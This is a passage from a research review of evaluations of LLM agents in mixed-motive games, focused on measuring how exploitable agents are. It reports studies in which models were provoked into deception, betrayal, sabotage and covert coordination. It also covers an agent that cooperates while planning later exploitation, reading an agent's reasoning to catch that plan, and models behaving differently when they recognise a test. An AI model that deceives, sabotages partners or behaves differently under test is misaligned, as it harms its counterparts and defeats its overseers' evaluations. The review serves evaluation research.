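Melting Pot also suggests tracking the strangers' average payoff to see whether the tested agents harm others. In the 2021 results, strangers generally earned more when they played with prosocial agents. Strangers can earn more because both sides gained or because they exploited the agent, so their payoff needs to be read alongside the agent's own.

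### The Concordia contest

Concordia applies the same approach to language models. Agents describe in words what they want to do, and a "game master", which is also a language model, decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a contest held in late 2024. It had five settings:

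- Contestants on a reality show talk and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.
- Friends with different tastes try to end up in the same pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to join a strike, which succeeds only if enough of them do.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

Twenty-five teams submitted final agents, all of which ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from 2024. The teams wrote only the surrounding prompts and code, such as the agent's memory, so the contest compared ways of building an agent around a weak model. Teams could practise on public scenarios during development, but the final evaluation used 14 new ones.

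The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the worst to the best result theoretically possible in each scenario. Because the scale doesn't depend on other agents' results, it avoids the rescaling problems in Melting Pot. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Several teams reported much higher scores during development, so they had probably fitted their agents to the practice scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer, which lowers a score for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

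Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to need. Labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with an expected score 10 to 20 percentage points lower. Discouraging antisocial behaviour is the closest of these skills to resisting exploitation, and the lowest-scoring agents were particularly weak at it.

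That finding is hard to interpret because only two of the settings the paper lists, the reality show and the strike, need this skill, and both also need persuasion and calculation. An agent that couldn't stop its colleagues from breaking a strike may have been bad at dealing with free-riders, or just bad at persuading people. With so few settings, a statistical model can't separate the two very well.

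The score is even less informative about exploitation in general. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides, and all the strangers in the practice phase were inclined to cooperate. Some of the final scenarios included uncooperative strangers to check that agents would adjust to them, but the average of 0.426 mixes both kinds, so it can't show how well an agent handles hostility. Suppose that two of the 14 scenarios were hostile. An agent that scored 0 in those two would still average 0.426 if it scored about 0.50 in the others, and so would an agent that scored 1 in the hostile scenarios and 0.33 in the rest.

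Smith and colleagues also describe the scoring in two ways. In their general method, an agent's score depends on how many players end up cooperating, while in the appendix it depends on the agent's own payoff. An agent that keeps cooperating with a cheat loses payoff, but it could raise its score under the first rule because it counts as one more cooperator.

After the main evaluation, the five best agents and the rational baseline played against each other. The agent that had ranked first in the main evaluation came last, below the baseline, and the one that had ranked fourth won. As in Axelrod's tournaments, changing the partners was enough to reorder the ranking. The ratings don't show whether the others exploited the former leader or it failed to coordinate with them.

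### Testing every possible history

Instead of choosing partners to test an agent against, researchers can work out how it would respond to anything its partners did. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy for a game in words and then turn it into a program. Half of the prompts requested a strategy that served the group (labelled Collective), and the other half requested a Selfish one. The researchers collected 9,216 programs for three games.

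A program is quick to run, so Willis and colleagues could test each one against every possible history of a short game. In a game with four players and seven rounds, each player sees only how many of the other three cooperated in the previous round. That number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so there is one possible history before the first round, four before the second, 16 before the third, and so on. The total is

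1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461

and a program's response to each of these makes up what the researchers call its fingerprint.

In the public-goods game, every contribution of 1 point doubles and all the players share the result. Averaged over all histories, Claude's Collective programs contributed 68 per cent of the time, GPT's 67 per cent and Gemini's 39 per cent. Three quarters of the histories end just before the last round, so this average mostly describes how programs play in that round. It also doesn't show when they cooperate, because a program that contributes only if at least two others contributed in the previous round has nearly the same average as one that contributes only if at least two others didn't.

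The full fingerprint does show this. Gemini's Collective programs were closest to a rule of contributing only if all three others had contributed in the previous round. Claude's and GPT's were closer to a rule of contributing if at least one other had. The next table shows how many points per round each rule would earn, from the second round onwards, if three players followed it and the fourth never contributed.

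| Rule of the three cooperative players | Each of the three | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute if at least one other did | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Contribute only if all three others did | 1 | 1 |

If all four players contributed, each would earn 2 points. The free-rider gains half a point under the lenient rule but loses a whole point under the strict one, so the strict rule is much harder to exploit. However, the three players who follow the strict rule earn only 1 point each, when they could have earned 1.5 by tolerating the free-rider. Researchers who define robustness as a small gain for exploiters would prefer the strict rule, and those who define it as a good payoff among difficult partners would prefer the lenient one.

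Exploitability figures for language models are only lower bounds, but programs that make no random choices also allow an exact measure, which Willis and colleagues don't compute. Against three of these programs, an attacker in a seven-round game has only 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, possible sequences of moves, so a computer could try them all and find the maximum. It could do the same for the 20 rounds that the researchers used in their other experiments, which allow about a million sequences. The result would apply only to the programs, not to an agent that decides each move by reading and writing text.

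### Total welfare and what users would copy

Willis and colleagues then mixed each model's Collective and Selfish programs in groups of 4 to 256 players and measured each group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible to the highest. In the public-goods game, Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every program was Selfish. Totals for Claude's and GPT's groups dropped sharply when only about 40 per cent of the programs were Collective, and GPT's groups came close to the lowest possible total when most programs were Selfish.

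A group's total payoff doesn't show how the gains were divided. If half the players in the public-goods game always contribute and half never do, the group scores 0.5, halfway up the scale. Each free-rider earns 2 points, while each contributor earns 1, the same as if nobody had contributed.

The last of the three analyses does take account of who gains. It simulates 512 users, each of whom has chosen a model and an attitude for their agent. After a few games, each user compares payoffs with one randomly chosen person and may copy that person's choice. The chance of copying is

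1 / (1 + e<sup>−gap</sup>)

where the gap is the other person's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user copies someone who did equally well half the time, and someone who did as well as possible while they did as badly as possible 73 per cent of the time. The table gives averages over the end of 100 simulations, each lasting 2,000 generations. In the collective-risk game, at least half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the common-resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows only if enough of it is left.

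| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, Selfish agents took over in every game and welfare collapsed. Small groups did better, probably because some contain only Collective agents by chance and do well enough that others copy them. If half of all users are Collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of four and in practically no groups of 64.

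This gives some idea of whether cooperative agents would survive in a population that contains exploiters, which neither a fingerprint nor a group total can show. Willis and colleagues note that the numbers depend on how strongly users respond to payoffs, although larger groups remained riskier when they varied that strength. The agents had no names and couldn't talk, so none could single out a free-rider. As in *CoopEval*, selection by payoff would quickly remove a saboteur that accepted low payoffs.

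### Scoring the reasoning and the messages too

Two agents can make the same moves for different reasons. One that yields to an extortioner may have calculated that yielding earns the highest score, or may not have noticed the extortion. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's actions, written reasoning and messages separately to try to capture such differences. The study tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games in four levels, from simple one-off choices to games with hidden roles. Fixed rules score the actions, and Claude Opus 4.5 judges the reasoning. A language model also sorts the messages into 15 types.

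The table shows scores out of 100 for some of the models at the hardest level.

| Model | Actions | Reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3 Deep Think | 81.5 | 90.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

The three models at the bottom, which do the most reasoning, scored highest for reasoning and lowest for messages. Xie and colleagues call this overthinking and undercommunicating. Similarly, agents in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations identified the saboteur but often failed to act on that knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest reasoning score of these five, so the judge does not appear to have favoured itself. The best models got better results than people did, but people were more consistent across the three scores.

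Xie and colleagues are mainly concerned about an agent that cooperates for several rounds while planning to exploit its partner later. Reading the agent's reasoning could reveal the plan before the betrayal, if the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing. The same method could also show whether a victim understands its situation. This would help interpret results like those of Jung and colleagues, where low scores could mean either blind compliance or self-interest. But a model that scores well on reasoning can still be exploited. In Foster's experiments, models worked out the correct equilibrium and then made the predictable choice anyway.

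### Provoking a behaviour on purpose

A test of how an agent responds to exploitation needs a counterpart that tries to exploit the agent. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that creates test situations from a tester's plain-language description of a behaviour. The system picks games from a catalogue of 135 or invents new ones, then changes the rules, the opponents or the instructions to make the behaviour tempting. It also writes code to check whether the behaviour occurred, and a language model judges the cases that code can't.

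Fig changed one public-goods game so that the other players raised their contributions after the tested model contributed generously twice. With this change, models tried to mislead the other players in 8 of 12 games, compared with 2 of 12 in the original version.

The researchers ran 204 scenarios with five models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max Prime) and told them to play to win. They left out Claude because it refused. The first column of figures shows how often the models attempted each behaviour. The second shows the change in percentage points, with its 95 per cent interval, for the 60 scenarios that had an unmodified version for comparison.

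| Behaviour | Attempted | Change due to Fig |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 79.6% | +14.7 (−2.7 to 35.1) |
| Deception | 54.8% | +5.9 (−4.5 to 17.6) |
| Betrayal | 49.7% | +9.4 (−15.2 to 31.9) |
| Sabotage | 43.1% | +16.0 (2.0 to 32.0) |
| Exploitation | 30.3% | +20.0 (1.1 to 44.4) |
| Covert coordination | 13.3% | −0.2 (−4.3 to 3.8) |

The average change of 10.9 points is statistically significant, but among the individual behaviours only sabotage and exploitation have intervals that exclude zero. The attempt rates come from scenarios that Fig built to encourage each behaviour, so they don't measure how often models betray or sabotage each other in ordinary use.

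"Exploitation" here means using a loophole in the rules, and all six behaviours are the tested model's own. A model could never sabotage anyone and still lose everything to the first partner that cheats it. Fig could also measure how a model responds to being cheated, because a tester can ask for any behaviour. Gu and colleagues use retaliation as an example. The opponent cooperates for some rounds and then defects, and the checks assess what the model does next.

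Human reviewers found the games in such a test more realistic when a script controlled only the opponent's key moves and a language model handled the rest. They judged 29 of 30 of these games realistic, compared with 13 of 30 when a fixed script controlled the opponent completely. Building the scenarios for one behaviour cost about $210, so a developer could afford to test quite a few kinds of exploiter, although each would still follow a plan written by Fig.

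### Whether more games are the answer

Some researchers doubt that game scores predict much about real interactions. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that more tests using the prisoner's dilemma are unlikely to help. Simple games are too far from real life, while in complicated ones it is hard to tell a cooperative agent from a clever one. Models also react strongly to wording, and have probably read about the classic games in training. An agent that cooperates because it is bad at pursuing its own goals may give false reassurance about its more capable successors. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is easy when the test looks nothing like its usual work.

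The point about wording is hard to dismiss, because Pal and colleagues made two models cooperate unconditionally with a defector by adding one sentence about not exploiting others. The point about weak strategic ability was stronger when Tilli made it in November 2025 than it is now, since weak strategy can't easily explain how GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its rivals in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation. Older results that show models cooperating may still reflect weak strategic ability, and most of the studies of forgiving or compliant models used small or old ones.

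Tilli proposes instead to study separate properties of agents, such as whether an agent keeps its promises, how well it judges others' trustworthiness and what it assumes about strangers. Some studies would measure how strongly an agent has a property, and others would work out how that property affects interactions between agents. Games would then test the resulting predictions. For example, if a developer predicts from an agent's measured assumptions about strangers that it will lose to a certain kind of cheat, a simulation can show whether it does.

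Tilli's list includes exploitability, which covers how easily other agents can exploit the agent and whether it protects itself or punishes exploiters. The distinction is useful, since an agent can be hard to exploit only because it never deals with anyone. But exploitability by definition depends on what a counterpart can do, so it is a poor fit for a method that studies one agent at a time. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICLR, allows for this by including properties that appear only when agents interact.

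### What each measure can miss

Evaluations should report both an agent's average payoff over many partners and the most an attacker could gain after looking for the agent's weaknesses. When partners reciprocate, always-cooperate has a good average but gives an attacker the most, while always-defect gives an attacker the least but has a poor average. Tit-for-tat does reasonably well on both measures.

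Melting Pot, Concordia, M3-Bench, Fig and the analyses by Willis and colleagues don't train an attacker against the tested agent, so they can't measure how the agent scores against one. Wang and colleagues measure this with optimised attackers, but they don't measure the agent's average score with honest partners. Combining the two measurements wouldn't be technically difficult. For example, a tester could measure an agent's score with Concordia's cooperative strangers, then let an attacker practise against the same agent in the same settings.

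| Measure | What it captures | An exploitable agent that could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Tested agents' payoff in resident mode | How a group does when a few strangers join | One that an invader eliminates while its neighbours take over its share |
| Tested agent's payoff in visitor mode | How a lone agent does among strangers | Always-cooperate, if the strangers are friendly |
| Strangers' payoff | Whether the agent harms others | Always-cooperate, because others profit from cheating it |
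| Universalisation | How an agent does with its own copies | Always-cooperate |
| Concordia's average score | Gains from cooperation in mostly friendly scenarios | One that fails only in the few hostile scenarios |
| Average cooperation over all histories | General willingness to cooperate | One that contributes mainly when the others don't |
| Total group payoff | How much the group produces | One that contributes while half the group takes a free ride |
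| Share of users after copying | Which agents spread in a population | One that rarely meets an exploiter because groups are small |
| M3-Bench's reasoning and message scores | How well an agent thinks and communicates | One that recognises a cheat, objects politely and pays anyway |
| Fig's attempt rates for harmful behaviour | How often an agent tries to harm others | One that never cheats and never responds to cheating |
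| Jung and colleagues' regime discrimination | Whether an agent treats extortionate and generous partners differently | One that trusts a partner who behaves well until the largest deal |
| Tewolde and colleagues' deviation rating | How little a user would regret choosing a model from a given set | One whose weakness no other model in the set happens to use |
| An optimised attacker's profit | The most that a search managed to take | One whose weakness the search didn't find |
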